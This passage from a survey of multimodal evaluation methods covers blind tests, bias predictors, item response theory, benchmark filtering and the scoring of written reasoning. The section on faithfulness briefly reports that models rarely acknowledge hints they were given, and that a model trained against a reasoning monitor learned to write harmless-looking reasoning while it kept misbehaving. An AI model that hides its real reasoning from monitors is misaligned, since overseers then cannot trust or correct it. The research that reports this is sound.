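
Swapping the question revealed a different fault. On MMBench, a general test of about twenty visual abilities, models given the right image but an unrelated question beat the baseline by 41 points. This can happen when only one answer option fits the picture. Madaan and colleagues think designers accidentally introduced this kind of clue while trying to remove clues from the text. A model that answers this way uses the image but can skip the reasoning the question was supposed to require.

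Averages can hide both faults. Models given the wrong image did barely better than the baseline on COCO as a whole, but they did much better on its questions about the relative location of objects. POPE largely avoids both faults because it asks questions with opposite answers, yes and no, about the same picture, so a model that ignores either the picture or the question can get both right only by luck.

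### Training a predictor on the test set

A blind test only finds the clues that the tested model already knows how to use. Brown and colleagues wanted to know what a model could learn to exploit, so they trained a predictor on the test questions themselves:

1. Remove the images or videos and split the test questions into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model on four of the parts, with the correct answers.
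3. Have it answer the fifth part, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat until every question has had its turn in the held-out part.

The predictor is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that received only text. Its accuracy over all five rounds estimates how much of the benchmark a model could solve from patterns in the text. Each question also gets a bias score s(x), the predictor's confidence in the correct answer when that question was held out.

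| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1% | 73.4% |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0% | 56.4% |
| MMMU | 34.9% | 43.5% |
| Video-MME | 35.3% | 41.7% |

The gains are largest on CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, two spatial perception tests whose designers generated the questions from templates. Some patterns are simple. More than half the counting questions in VSI-Bench have an answer of three or less, so "2" is a good guess. In its questions about the order in which objects appear, all fifty correct answers that include a clock put it fourth.

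Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to predict answers from features they chose by hand, such as the type of question and the objects it mentions. It takes less compute than the language model and, unlike that model, let them see which features mattered. It got 75.5% on CV-Bench. For VSI-Bench questions about object size, it relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object, as a person would with the refrigerator.

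One objection is that the predictor had been given four fifths of the answers, while the models people test presumably have not. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B wasn't using the patterns in the answers. It scored 25.0% on VSI-Bench, less than the 34.0% it would have got by always giving the most common answer.

Brown and colleagues answer this with a second experiment, in which they trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made the same way as VSI-Bench's but from different videos. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. A developer who saw only the first figure might have thought the model had become much better at judging space, but nearly all of the gain was possible without the videos.

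Asadi and colleagues did something similar with chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from the public training set of the ReXVQA benchmark, with the images removed. On a held-out test set, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

### Estimating what each question draws on

The methods above usually sort questions into those that a model can answer without the image and those that it can't. In *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026) treat this as a matter of degree instead. Item response theory is a method from psychology that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from a table of right and wrong answers. In its common form, the chance of a correct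 answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

Their version, M3IRT, splits these quantities into parts for the image, the text and the combination of the two. Every model answers every question in four formats: complete, without the image, without the text, and without either. Let I be 1 if the model gets the image and 0 if not, and let T be the same for the text. Then the chance of a correct answer is σ(z), with

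```
z =  a_base·θ_base − b_base
   + I·(a_image·θ_image + b_image)
   + T·(a_text·θ_text + b_text)
   + I·T·(a_cross·θ_cross + b_cross)
```

Each θ belongs to a model, and each a and b belongs to a question. The last line applies only when the model has both inputs, and it captures what they add together beyond what each adds alone. The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign before the three later ability terms, which would make more able models do worse. The signs here follow the paper's definition of ability. Uebayashi and colleagues call b_cross the "cross-modal difficulty", which is confusing because a high value makes the complete question easier.

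They fitted the model to the answers of 24 multimodal models on three benchmarks. A question about a table of figures got a high b_cross because the numbers are only in the image and the request is only in the text. A question answerable from knowledge of artists got a low b_cross. The estimates also distinguished the leading models on MMMU. The top scorer had high cross-modal ability, while the next two relied mainly on their text ability.

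To test the method, the researchers spoiled half of each benchmark by swapping images or texts between questions, then used the method to select a small set of questions for ranking the models. On MMMU, a simpler version of the method needed only 3% of the questions to produce a ranking that correlated at 0.9 with the original one. When this version selected half of the questions, 24% of those selected were spoiled, compared with an expected 50% under random selection. However, many swapped questions have no sensible answer, which probably makes them easier to detect than a well-formed question that contains a clue to its answer.

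The estimates also describe these models more than the questions. Nine crowdworkers answered 200 questions from each benchmark with the image, the text or both. Their benefit from having both correlated weakly with b_cross on SEED-Bench (0.35), hardly at all on MMMU (0.08) and slightly negatively on MathVista (−0.16). The workers did badly on MMMU and MathVista even with the complete question, so those two correlations may not mean much.

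### What happens to scores after filtering

Testers can delete the questions that give away the answer and score the models again. Asadi and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks without showing them the images, then deleted every question that at least one model got right. About a quarter of each benchmark was left.

| | MMMU-Pro, before → after | MedXpertQA-MM, before → after | MicroVQA, before → after |
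|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

Gemini-3-Pro stayed first throughout, but the other two models swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that clues in the text had distorted the original rankings. The evidence is weak, because after cleaning the two models were only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and about ten apart on MedXpertQA-MM.

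Luck also explains part of the cut. If a benchmark had five options per question and no clues to the answers, at least one of three blind models guessing independently would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and this procedure would delete those questions. The actual cuts of 74% to 77% are larger, so some questions did give their answers away, but the procedure must also have deleted many sound ones.

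The remaining questions are also biased, because they are the ones that all three models guess wrong from the text alone. A model that relies even slightly on the text will therefore be misled. This may be why GPT-5.1 fell to 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures.

The same thing seems to have happened with MedQA-MM, the set of 1,000 questions that Wang and colleagues kept after filtering and repairs. Models scored 12.3% on it with the options alone and 5.2% when they also had the question text. Unless the models often refused to answer, the question text must usually point to a wrong option. Wang and colleagues call the set "shortcut-mitigated" and do not claim it is free of shortcuts.

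Brown and colleagues filtered more gradually. They removed a small batch of the questions with the highest bias scores, retrained the predictor on the rest, and repeated, because deleting one pattern can expose another. On the filtered VSI-Bench, the LLaVA-Video model with the extra training scored 48.7% with the videos, down from 57.1%, and 32.0% without them, down from 44.7%. The gap grew from about 12 points to about 17, which is an improvement, but the questions still contain many patterns that a model can exploit without the videos.

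Filtering also goes out of date. MMMU-Pro excludes the MMMU questions that text-only models could answer, yet GPT-5.1 got 48% of MMMU-Pro right without the images.

The largest clean-up is *Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026), which covers 24,416 questions from 14 video benchmarks. It uses six tests, each withholding something a viewer would have. Three models took each test, and a question failed if all three still answered it correctly.

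| Test | What the models received besides the question | Accuracy | Questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | nothing | 34–36% | 2,751 |
| Audio | a transcript of the soundtrack | 46–48% | 1,685 |
| Narrative | written captions from regular intervals | 43–45% | 6,703 |
| Center frame | the middle frame | 40–43% | 5,882 |
| Shuffling | the frames in random order | 51–52% | 8,280 |
| Bag of frames | single frames, matched to the text by similarity | 31–33% | 4,309 |

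Chance was 25.6%. After some corrections by hand, Lim and colleagues removed 54% of the questions and described them as solvable "without visual input or temporal context". Most of the removed questions were solvable without temporal context. The blind test flagged only 11% of all the questions, and in the three tests that flagged the most, the models received captions, a frame or all the frames.

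Requiring three models to agree greatly reduces the effect of luck. If all three had guessed at random and independently, about 10% of the questions would have failed at least one test. Lim and colleagues also report that 92.7% of the questions were solvable under a looser rule that required only one correct answer from one model in any test. That figure means very little, because eighteen random guesses would include a correct one for more than 99% of the questions.

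On the 11,332 questions that remained, GPT-4o scored 27.5% and most open models scored between 26% and 37%. Lim and colleagues conclude that current models are barely better than chance at understanding video. But some of those open models were used to filter the questions, and a model will do badly on questions selected partly because it got them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in the filtering, scored 46.7%.

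Lim and colleagues provide better evidence that the filter selected for something real. When they told one model, Eagle2.5, which part of the video contained the answer, its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.8% on the questions the filter kept, but only from 78.0% to 80.8% on the questions it removed. Finding the right moment mattered much more for the questions the filter kept.

### Answerable without the image, or answered without it?

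A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one, just as a person who knows how tall refrigerators usually are may still look at the one in the picture. Wang and colleagues define a "route" as an input from which a model could get the answer, and don't claim that the model used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) likewise states that an individual answer doesn't show whether the model ignored an image it was given, and that comparing its answers with and without the image gives only indirect evidence.

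A more direct test is to change the image so that the correct answer changes. Gu and colleagues did this with 40 NEJM questions, replacing each image with one that matched a previously wrong option and leaving the text alone. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini-2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They see this as a sign of brittle visual reasoning but add that the new images may have been harder to read.

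The result is also evidence that the models used the images. GPT-5 gave the correct answer for the new image on about half of the questions. The text was unchanged and the old answers were now wrong, so a model that ignored the image would have repeated its old answers and scored far lower.

None of these studies used linked sub-questions, so they can't show how many unsupported correct answers come from questions that give the answer away. Huang and colleagues' MMEvalPro results come closest. GPT-4o got about half of the original questions right without the images, and when it had the images, about a third of its answers to the original questions were correct but unsupported. Given these figures, GPT-4o could have answered all, some or none of that third without the images. Finding out would require comparing its answers with and without the images, question by question.

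### Questions that need the image but not the skill

Even a question that passes the blind test can let a model avoid the skill it was meant to test. Medical images often contain arrows, labels or other marks added by hand. A model needs the image to see an arrow, but it may then not need to find the abnormality itself. Wang and colleagues found 856 strong candidates for such hints in their six datasets. They note that an arrow is sometimes a legitimate part of the question, as when a model is asked what the arrow points at.

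*Video-Oasis* has the same difficulty with shuffled frames. Its shuffling test is meant to catch questions that don't depend on the order of events, and it flagged 1,758 that no other test had caught. Human reviewers put 804 of them back because answering those required knowing the order. The models had answered them correctly with the frames out of order, perhaps by working out the order from the content or by guessing well. So a model's success without some piece of information doesn't prove that the question can be answered without it.

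Designers can avoid some of this by building questions that nobody can answer without every input. Kim, Bang and colleagues (2025) found in *OMHBench* that Gemini 3 Flash could answer 70–80% of the questions in five earlier benchmarks for sound, pictures and text with either the sound or the picture missing. For their own benchmark, they start with three small tables of different facts about the same ten companies, countries or foods. They turn one table into a written report, one into a chart and one into a spoken conversation, and replace the names with letters so that general knowledge doesn't help. Each full question takes three steps, one in each medium. Two of those steps might be to find the company with a given amount of goodwill, which only the chart shows, and then look up its inventory, which is only in the report.

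This works as intended, since Gemini 3 Flash could answer almost none of the questions when Kim and colleagues removed one of the three inputs. They also made six versions of each question, with the same facts and answer but the media in a different order.

| Accuracy on the simpler half of the benchmark | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-Omni 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Speech first, then text, then image | 98.4% | 77.0% |
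| Image first, then text, then speech | 60.2% | 16.0% |
| Average of all six orders | 78.3% | 46.8% |
| All six versions right | 32.2% | 2.3% |

So even with the leaks closed, a model can answer a question correctly in one form and fail it in another. But closing them limits the test to one kind of question, a chain of three lookups and comparisons in tables. This format probably can't be used to ask about a ripe banana or why a film character faked his death.

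The design also doesn't rule out unsupported correct answers. In the simpler half of the benchmark, the middle step is a comparison that picks out one company. A model that reads a bar in the chart as 52 when it is 50 will still pick the right company if all the other bars are much lower. It can then reach the correct final answer, but it will give the wrong height for the bar if asked.

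## Third view: the written reasoning should be marked

When a model misreads a bar in a chart, the wrong height may appear in any reasoning it writes out before answering. People who hold the third view therefore want evaluators to mark the chain of thought even when the final answer is right, as a mathematics teacher marks the working.

In an example from *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026), LLaVA-v1.6-7B was asked which of three Xbox consoles in a picture was the smallest. It correctly chose the middle one, but in its reasoning it described that console as larger than the others. A separate sub-question might also have caught the mistake, but the written reasoning ought to be a better guide to how the model reached its answer, because the model wrote both in the same response.

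There is some evidence that good steps and good answers go together. On science and mathematics problems with figures, *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) found that reasoning chains ending in a correct answer consistently got higher marks for their steps than chains ending in a wrong one. As with lift, easy problems alone could produce this pattern.

### Looking for the key steps

In *MME-CoT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mark each chain of reasoning against a worked solution. Their benchmark has 837 reasoning questions and 293 perception questions that need little reasoning. For each reasoning question, GPT-4o drafted a solution from the correct answer, and human annotators reduced it to the key steps needed to reach that answer. Some key steps describe the picture and others draw a conclusion. If a question had several solutions, the annotators listed the key steps for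 each.

GPT-4o then marks the chain in two ways. For recall, it looks for each key step in the chain. For precision, it splits the chain into steps, sets aside background information, and judges whether each remaining step is correct:

```
recall    = key steps found in the chain ÷ all key steps
precision = correct steps ÷ all steps that describe the image or draw a conclusion
F1        = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall)
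```

When there are several solutions, recall uses the one the chain matches best. A step not on the list still counts as correct for precision if it is logically sound or describes the picture accurately.

One question shows two similar triangles, ABC and DEF, with AB = 45, BC = 15 and EF = 3, and asks for DE. AB/DE equals BC/EF, so DE is 9. The annotators listed five key steps: the lengths in the figure, the similarity, the ratio, the result of 9, and the choice of option D. Qwen2-VL-7B wrote a short, clean solution and got 5/5 for recall and 8/8 for precision. QVQ-72B, which writes long chains and checks itself along the way, also arrived at 9 but got 4/5 and 18/19. The missing key step seems to be the similarity of ABC and DEF, because QVQ used it but repeatedly mislabeled the smaller triangle as ADE.

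Two of the five key steps just state the final answer. A response that said only "DE is 9, so the answer is D" would get 40% for recall and 100% for precision without any reasoning.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct answers on reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 (sample of 150 questions) | 92.0% | 49.3% | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% | 40.6% |
| QVQ-72B | 80.2% | 50.5% | 62.0% | 41.0% |
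| Virgo-72B | 79.5% | 49.2% | 60.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.6% | 32.0% | 42.1% | 26.0% |

Jiang and colleagues point out that QVQ and Virgo got more answers right than GPT-4o but covered fewer key steps. They infer that models with long reasoning chains sometimes skip steps on the way to a correct answer. But the differences are two points at most. The averages also include wrong answers, so they don't show how often a correct answer came with steps missing.

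Low recall can also mean that a model writes little. Barrios and Jin's benchmark, CRYSTAL, averages 11.6 reference steps per question, and a program pairs each written step with at most one reference step of similar meaning. GPT-5 wrote 5.3 steps on average, with 92.5% precision and 47.9% recall. Barrios and Jin found the same imbalance in 19 of 20 models, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote 17 steps per question. They call the imbalance "cherry-picking", but five written steps can match at most five of about twelve reference steps, so GPT-5's recall could hardly have been higher unless it wrote more.

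### Scoring the reasoning as a tree

A list of steps doesn't show which conclusion rests on which evidence. *RPTS* (Wang and Zang, 2026) therefore arranges the reasoning as a tree. The leaves are pieces of evidence (pictures or text), and each node above them is a conclusion drawn from the nodes below it. GPT-4 first rewrites the model's chain of reasoning in this form.

Each step then gets a score s between 0 and 1. If the step reads something off a picture, the score is the step's similarity in meaning to the annotators' description. For any other step, GPT-4 judges whether the conclusion follows from its premises. If that score is below 0.5, GPT-4 judges the step again with all the text clues and earlier conclusions as premises. The new score is reduced by a fifth, and the step keeps the higher of the two scores.

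The weight of a step depends on its height h, the number of links on the longest path from the step down to a leaf:

```
w    = λ^|h_f − h|
RPTS = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_N·s_N) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)
```

The height h_f gets the most weight, and λ controls how fast the weights shrink above and below it. Wang and Zang use h_f = 1 and λ = 0.9, so the steps that draw directly on the evidence count most, and a step at height 7 has about half their weight. With λ = 1, the score is a plain average.

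Their benchmark has 390 problems, each asking whether a statement is true. In an invented problem of this kind, the statement is that some books got wet. A photo shows a box with water in it, and the text says that it rained all night, that the box was in the garden, and that the books were inside. Suppose a model mistakes the water for dead leaves:

| Step | Drawn from | Height | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
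|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box is full of dead leaves | photo | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Rain fell on the box | two text clues | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| The box was open, so rain got in | the two steps above | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| The books got wet | the step above and a text clue | 3 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.81 |

The score is 2.83 ÷ 3.71, or 0.76. Wang and Zang count a correct answer as badly reasoned if its score is below 0.5, so this one passes, although the model misread the only photo. Even if the first step had scored zero, the overall score would be 0.68. The method catches chains that are poor throughout, but it can miss a single serious mistake.

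### How often the reasoning was flawed

When Wang and Zang removed the correct answers with low scores, some models lost far more than others:

| | Accuracy | Accuracy after removal | Approximate share of correct answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 84% | 2% |
| InternVL2-76B | 73% | 70% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 79% | 66% | 15% |
| Llava-v1.5-7B | 64% | 48% | 25% |
| Llava-Next-7B | 62% | 32% | 47% |

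Half of the statements are true, so random guessing would score 50%, and Llava-Next-7B's 62% probably includes many lucky guesses. The results also depend on how the steps are weighted. For InternVL2-26B, the share of problems with a correct answer but a low score was about 10% when all steps counted equally, and 18% when the first steps counted for much more than the rest (λ = 0.2).

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an older medical study, found a higher rate for GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images and was strong for its time. GPT-4V answered 207 picture quizzes from the journal NEJM, with a prompt that asked it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, then reason to an answer. It got 81.6% right, compared with 77.8% for physicians who couldn't look anything up. Nine physicians,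 who had the journal's own explanations, then marked the three sections of its reasoning.

The physicians found a flaw in at least one section of the explanation for 35.5% of the correct answers. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of them, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognize that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. A model may reach the right diagnosis despite a poor description because it doesn't always need the image. In blind tests by Gu and colleagues, GPT-5 answered about two thirds of their NEJM questions without any image. Some of the flaws may have been minor, since the physicians could mark a section "partially correct" for missing small details.

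Text-only mathematics has the same problem. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a study in which the rate of faulty reasoning chains with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

### How reliable the markers are

These rates depend on who does the marking. In Jin and colleagues' study, a second physician marked 34 of the cases. Agreement between the two markings, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.70 for the reasoning, 0.56 for the medical knowledge and 0.47 for the image descriptions, where most of the flaws were. Physicians who had answered more of the quizzes correctly tended to find more flaws, so those who scored lower may have missed some.

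Model judges are cheaper than human ones, and their scores are sometimes fairly close. Wang and Zang compared five of them with human scores for 200 reasoning chains. GPT-4 was the closest, with an average error of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale, while Llama-3-8B was off by 0.231. An error of 0.1 is tolerable in an average over many chains, but it can easily move a single chain's score across the 0.5 threshold.

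Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, tested judges on the case that matters most here, a correct answer with a mistake in its reasoning. They took reasoning chains with correct answers and had a model insert one error into each without changing the answer. The error could be a misreading of the picture, a faulty inference or a slip such as a wrong unit. A judge then saw the clean and altered chains side by side and had to pick the better one. Chen and colleagues report that many judges were poor at noticing errors in reasoning, and that even GPT-series models had systematic weaknesses as judges. Marking a real benchmark is harder, because the judge has no clean copy to compare. *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) also cites a benchmark on which many general models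 had trouble identifying errors step by step.

### The text may not describe the computation

Even a perfect marker can only judge the text. Lee and Hockenmaier note that researchers use "faithful" to mean either that a chain is consistent with the question and its own earlier steps, or that it accurately represents how the model got its answer. A reader can check the first from the text alone, but marking can show whether the model reached its answer properly only if the chain is faithful in the second sense.

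Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain by itself can't establish this. A language model computes along many paths at once, and its chain is a single line of text that omits most of them. Their evidence comes mainly from text-only models and suggests that a marker could mark a chain too generously or too harshly.

Written reasoning may contain a mistake that the model didn't rely on. Suppose a question asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is 16 cm, then adds 13 instead and gets the correct total of 30 cm. Barez and colleagues call this "silent error correction". A marker who sees the 16 might think the answer was luck, but the model must have got the 13 from somewhere.

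A chain may also look perfect but describe a method the model didn't use. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found that it partly relied on something like a memorized table of approximate sums. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying digits, as taught in school. In other experiments, where researchers put an answer in the prompt as a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note the criticism that such tests can overstate the problem, but they consider it a risk at any notable rate.

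They also discuss the view that a model may need its written steps to solve hard problems, which would make those steps part of the computation. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) cites a finding that fits this view. When researchers inserted errors into the reasoning of video models, the models corrected them in under 10% of cases. So the text can strongly influence the answer, but whether it does probably has to be tested for each task.

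### Swapping the picture behind the reasoning

For questions about images, one such test is to change the image and see whether the answer changes. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) did this in *Beyond Accuracy* with 400 medical questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks. They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one with extra training on medical text, and one with extra training on medical images and text. For each question, they replaced the image with a random one from the same benchmark. They also used lists of words such as "shows", "left" and "irregular" to find responses that described visual details.

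| | Original | Trained on text | Trained on images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the right image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Responses that described visual details | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| Same answer after the swap, all responses | 51.8% | 50.0% | 60.2% |
| Same answer after the swap, responses with visual details | 54.5% | 53.4% | 60.9% |
| Visual details and the same answer, as a share of all responses | 38% | 40% | 43% |

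Zafar and colleagues call the last row the "hallucinated visual reasoning rate". Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary of the study for general readers, mistakenly presents these figures as shares of the visual claims. The answer actually stayed the same in more than half of the responses with visual details.

The third and fourth rows are almost equal. A response full of visual details was no more likely to depend on the image than any other response, so a marker shouldn't take such details as evidence that the model used what it described.

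The measure's name is too strong, though, because the answer to "Is the liver normal?" will often be the same for two different patients, even if the model examines both scans carefully. The study has no baseline for such coincidences. They probably matter, because answers stayed the same least often on PMC-VQA, which has four options per question, and more often on PathVQA and VQA-RAD, which include many yes/no questions. The word lists also don't show whether a description is true. A follow-up, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), measures how many of the visual claims in a model's descriptions remain when the image is removed.

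Fan, Li and Zhuang (2026), in *Chains That See, Answers That Don't*, made a similar swap with videos. They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on Video-MME, the predecessor of Video-MME-v2. Their prompt required at least five numbered steps, each citing a frame, before the answer. When they substituted a different video, the new reasoning chain shared only 12–14% of its content words with the old one, and the answer changed in 60–67% of the cases where both responses gave one. In one example, the larger model was asked about two Spider-Men drinking tea but shown a baseball game. It described the game and wrote that none of the options applied.

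The chains clearly depended on the video, but they didn't make the answers better:

| | Answer only | With forced reasoning, strict scoring | With forced reasoning, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (300 questions) | 61.7% | 56.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (396 questions) | 59.1% | 51.8% | 53.3% |

Strict scoring counts a response as wrong if it doesn't state its choice clearly, which explains part of the drop. After correction for multiple tests, only the smaller model's drop under strict scoring was statistically significant. Fan and colleagues chose strict scoring as their main measure after seeing the data.

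This result poses a problem for the third view. Both models often found the right answer without writing any reasoning, so the chains they wrote on request may have had little to do with how they would otherwise have answered. But the answers they gave after writing a chain may still have depended on it. Fan and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may have made mistakes in its steps and carried them into its answer. The result may also not hold for models trained to reason at length. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that such models gain steadily from further steps, while ordinary instruction-following models change little.

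### A written mistake is still a mistake

People who want to mark the reasoning can accept all of this and still defend the practice, because a doctor may act on a model's description of a scan whether or not the model used it to reach the diagnosis. In one of Jin and colleagues' quizzes, GPT-4V referred to three CT images when there were only two, and a user who read that might rely on it.

Zafar and colleagues, for example, asked whether a patient's liver was normal but replaced the abdominal scan with a chest X-ray. The text-trained model wrote that a chest X-ray doesn't give a detailed view of the liver, but still described the liver as normal. A reader can see that this conclusion is unjustified without knowing how the model computed it.

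Barez and colleagues partly agree. They accept that a reasonable explanation can help a doctor check a diagnosis even if the model reached it another way, but they warn that it can also create too much trust. They also cite an experiment in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continued to misbehave. Developers who train on the marks could therefore make them less informative.

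This defence is sound within limits, but it turns the marks into a measure of how good the explanation is. A bad explanation is no reason to take credit away from a correct answer. It would be clearer to publish both the share of answers that are right and the share that are right and well explained.

### Marking the chain or asking again

Marking the written reasoning and asking separate sub-questions can give different verdicts on the same answer. In the picture of eleven blocks, a model might write "nine visible and two hidden, so eleven" and then answer 8 when asked separately for the number of visible blocks. Its written reasoning would pass even though it failed the sub-question. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' angle problem, GPT-4o used the right formula in its working but chose a wrong one when asked for the formula separately.

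A marker sees only what the model writes. If the written reasoning never mentions the visible blocks, the marker can't tell whether the model counted them correctly, incorrectly or not at all. With a sub-question, the model has to give the count, and a program can check it against a key without a judge. But the model answers the sub-question in a new response, and it may read the picture differently the second time.

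Asking a model to write out its reasoning can also change the answer being tested. On MME-CoT's perception questions, InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy fell by 6.8 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Sub-questions asked in separate conversations do not affect the original answer.

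## Fourth view: a failed sub-question may not mean a missing skill

Failing a separate sub-question doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. Defenders of the fourth view argue against calling unsupported correct answers shortcuts because the model may have found the answer by a sound route that doesn't need the sub-skill, or it may have the sub-skill and fail the sub-question for some other reason.

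Both arguments draw on the study of infants and animals. The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), separates competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. When researchers showed them puppet shows in which objects floated in mid-air, they stared for longer, as if surprised.

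Other failures remain even when the test is fairer. Chimpanzees don't have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language. Firestone wants researchers to do the same with machines, adapting the test to them and checking whether they still fail.

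Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply this to language models and name two mistakes. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means assuming that a model's method isn't general because it differs from the human one. "Auxiliary oversight" means assuming that a failed test always shows a missing ability, when some incidental demand of the test may have caused the failure. They complain that researchers often check whether a model's successes have some explanation other than ability, but rarely do the same for its failures.

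### Another valid route

A list of sub-tasks is a designer's hypothesis about how people solve a problem. Suppose a picture shows a 4 × 4 × 4 cube of blocks with three missing from the top. A person can subtract three from 64 and answer 61 without counting the visible blocks. If then asked how many blocks are visible, the person might easily be off by one, but that error would not mean the 61 was a guess.

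Rim and colleagues allow for this by describing their hierarchies for the visible and hidden counts as hypotheses, "not steps every counting strategy must take". In their tests, both people and models did better on structures with fewer gaps, and they point out that one can count a nearly full block by subtracting its empty spaces. But fuller structures are also more regular, so this result doesn't show that anyone counted the gaps.

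The people in the study also gave unsupported correct answers. When they got the number of visible blocks wrong, they still got the total right about 59% of the time. Given their overall accuracy, about one in six of their correct totals came with a wrong visible count. A rule that gives no credit for such answers would have to apply to the people in the study too.

One objection is that a method can work on the test items and fail on others. Millière and Rathkopf agree that a method should be judged by whether it also works on new items. In their example, a network that has learned a general method of addition is competent at addition even if no human adds that way, but a network with a huge table of memorized sums is not, because it can't do new ones.

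The same standard can separate good and bad ways of counting blocks. One model might multiply height by width by depth and subtract the gaps, while another ignores the gaps. Both would be right about every full box and might fail the question about visible blocks. To tell them apart, a tester needs structures with a few blocks missing, where the second method fails. If a model still gets the totals right and can say how many blocks are missing, gap counting is a better explanation than a shortcut. Sparse, irregular structures would be a harder test because they can have more gaps than blocks.

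### Can designers rule out other routes?

Designers can leave fewer alternative routes to an answer by writing sub-questions about facts instead of steps. In *STRAND*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 977 yes/no target questions about 88 videos, with an average of 2.6 sub-questions each. A model gets credit only if it answers the target and all its sub-questions correctly. They argue that a model has to establish the same facts whichever route it takes to the answer. Annotators looked for a different set of facts that would also be enough to answer the target, and found one for only 5.8% of targets. In a separate check, three annotators each chose the smallest sufficient set of facts for 100 targets, and all three chose the same set for 92 of them.

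The best evidence against the argument that models reach right answers by other routes comes from Qwen3-VL-32B. It answered 59.8% of the targets correctly, but only 42.0% correctly along with all their sub-questions. So it got about 18% of all targets right while failing at least one sub-question. Annotators had found an alternative set of facts for roughly a third as many targets.

However, a model may also need fewer facts than the sub-questions cover. In one football video, player 24 passes to player 22, whose shot player 1 blocks, and then player 10 shoots. The target question is whether player 1 blocks player 10's shot, and the answer is no. One of the four sub-questions is whether player 24 passed to player 22. A model that missed the pass but saw player 1 block player 22's shot still has a good reason to answer no. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that requiring correct answers to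 all four sub-questions is stricter than logically necessary. Scoring models on only the smallest set of sub-questions sufficient to answer the target would show how much the stricter requirement affects the results.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) takes the opposite view for text-only models. The study gave models a correct plan for answering a question in steps. Some models answered the question correctly when asked directly but got the intermediate facts wrong when they followed the plan. Because the plan was correct, the study suggests that the direct answers may have come from shortcuts.

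But a sound plan may not be the only one, and working in steps can itself cause mistakes. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that asks itself sub-questions before it answers. On 500 questions about photographs, it corrected 69 of the original model's wrong answers but got 42 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly. Most of those 42 were simple questions, such as the color of an object, which the model could have answered in one step.

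### When the wording causes the failure

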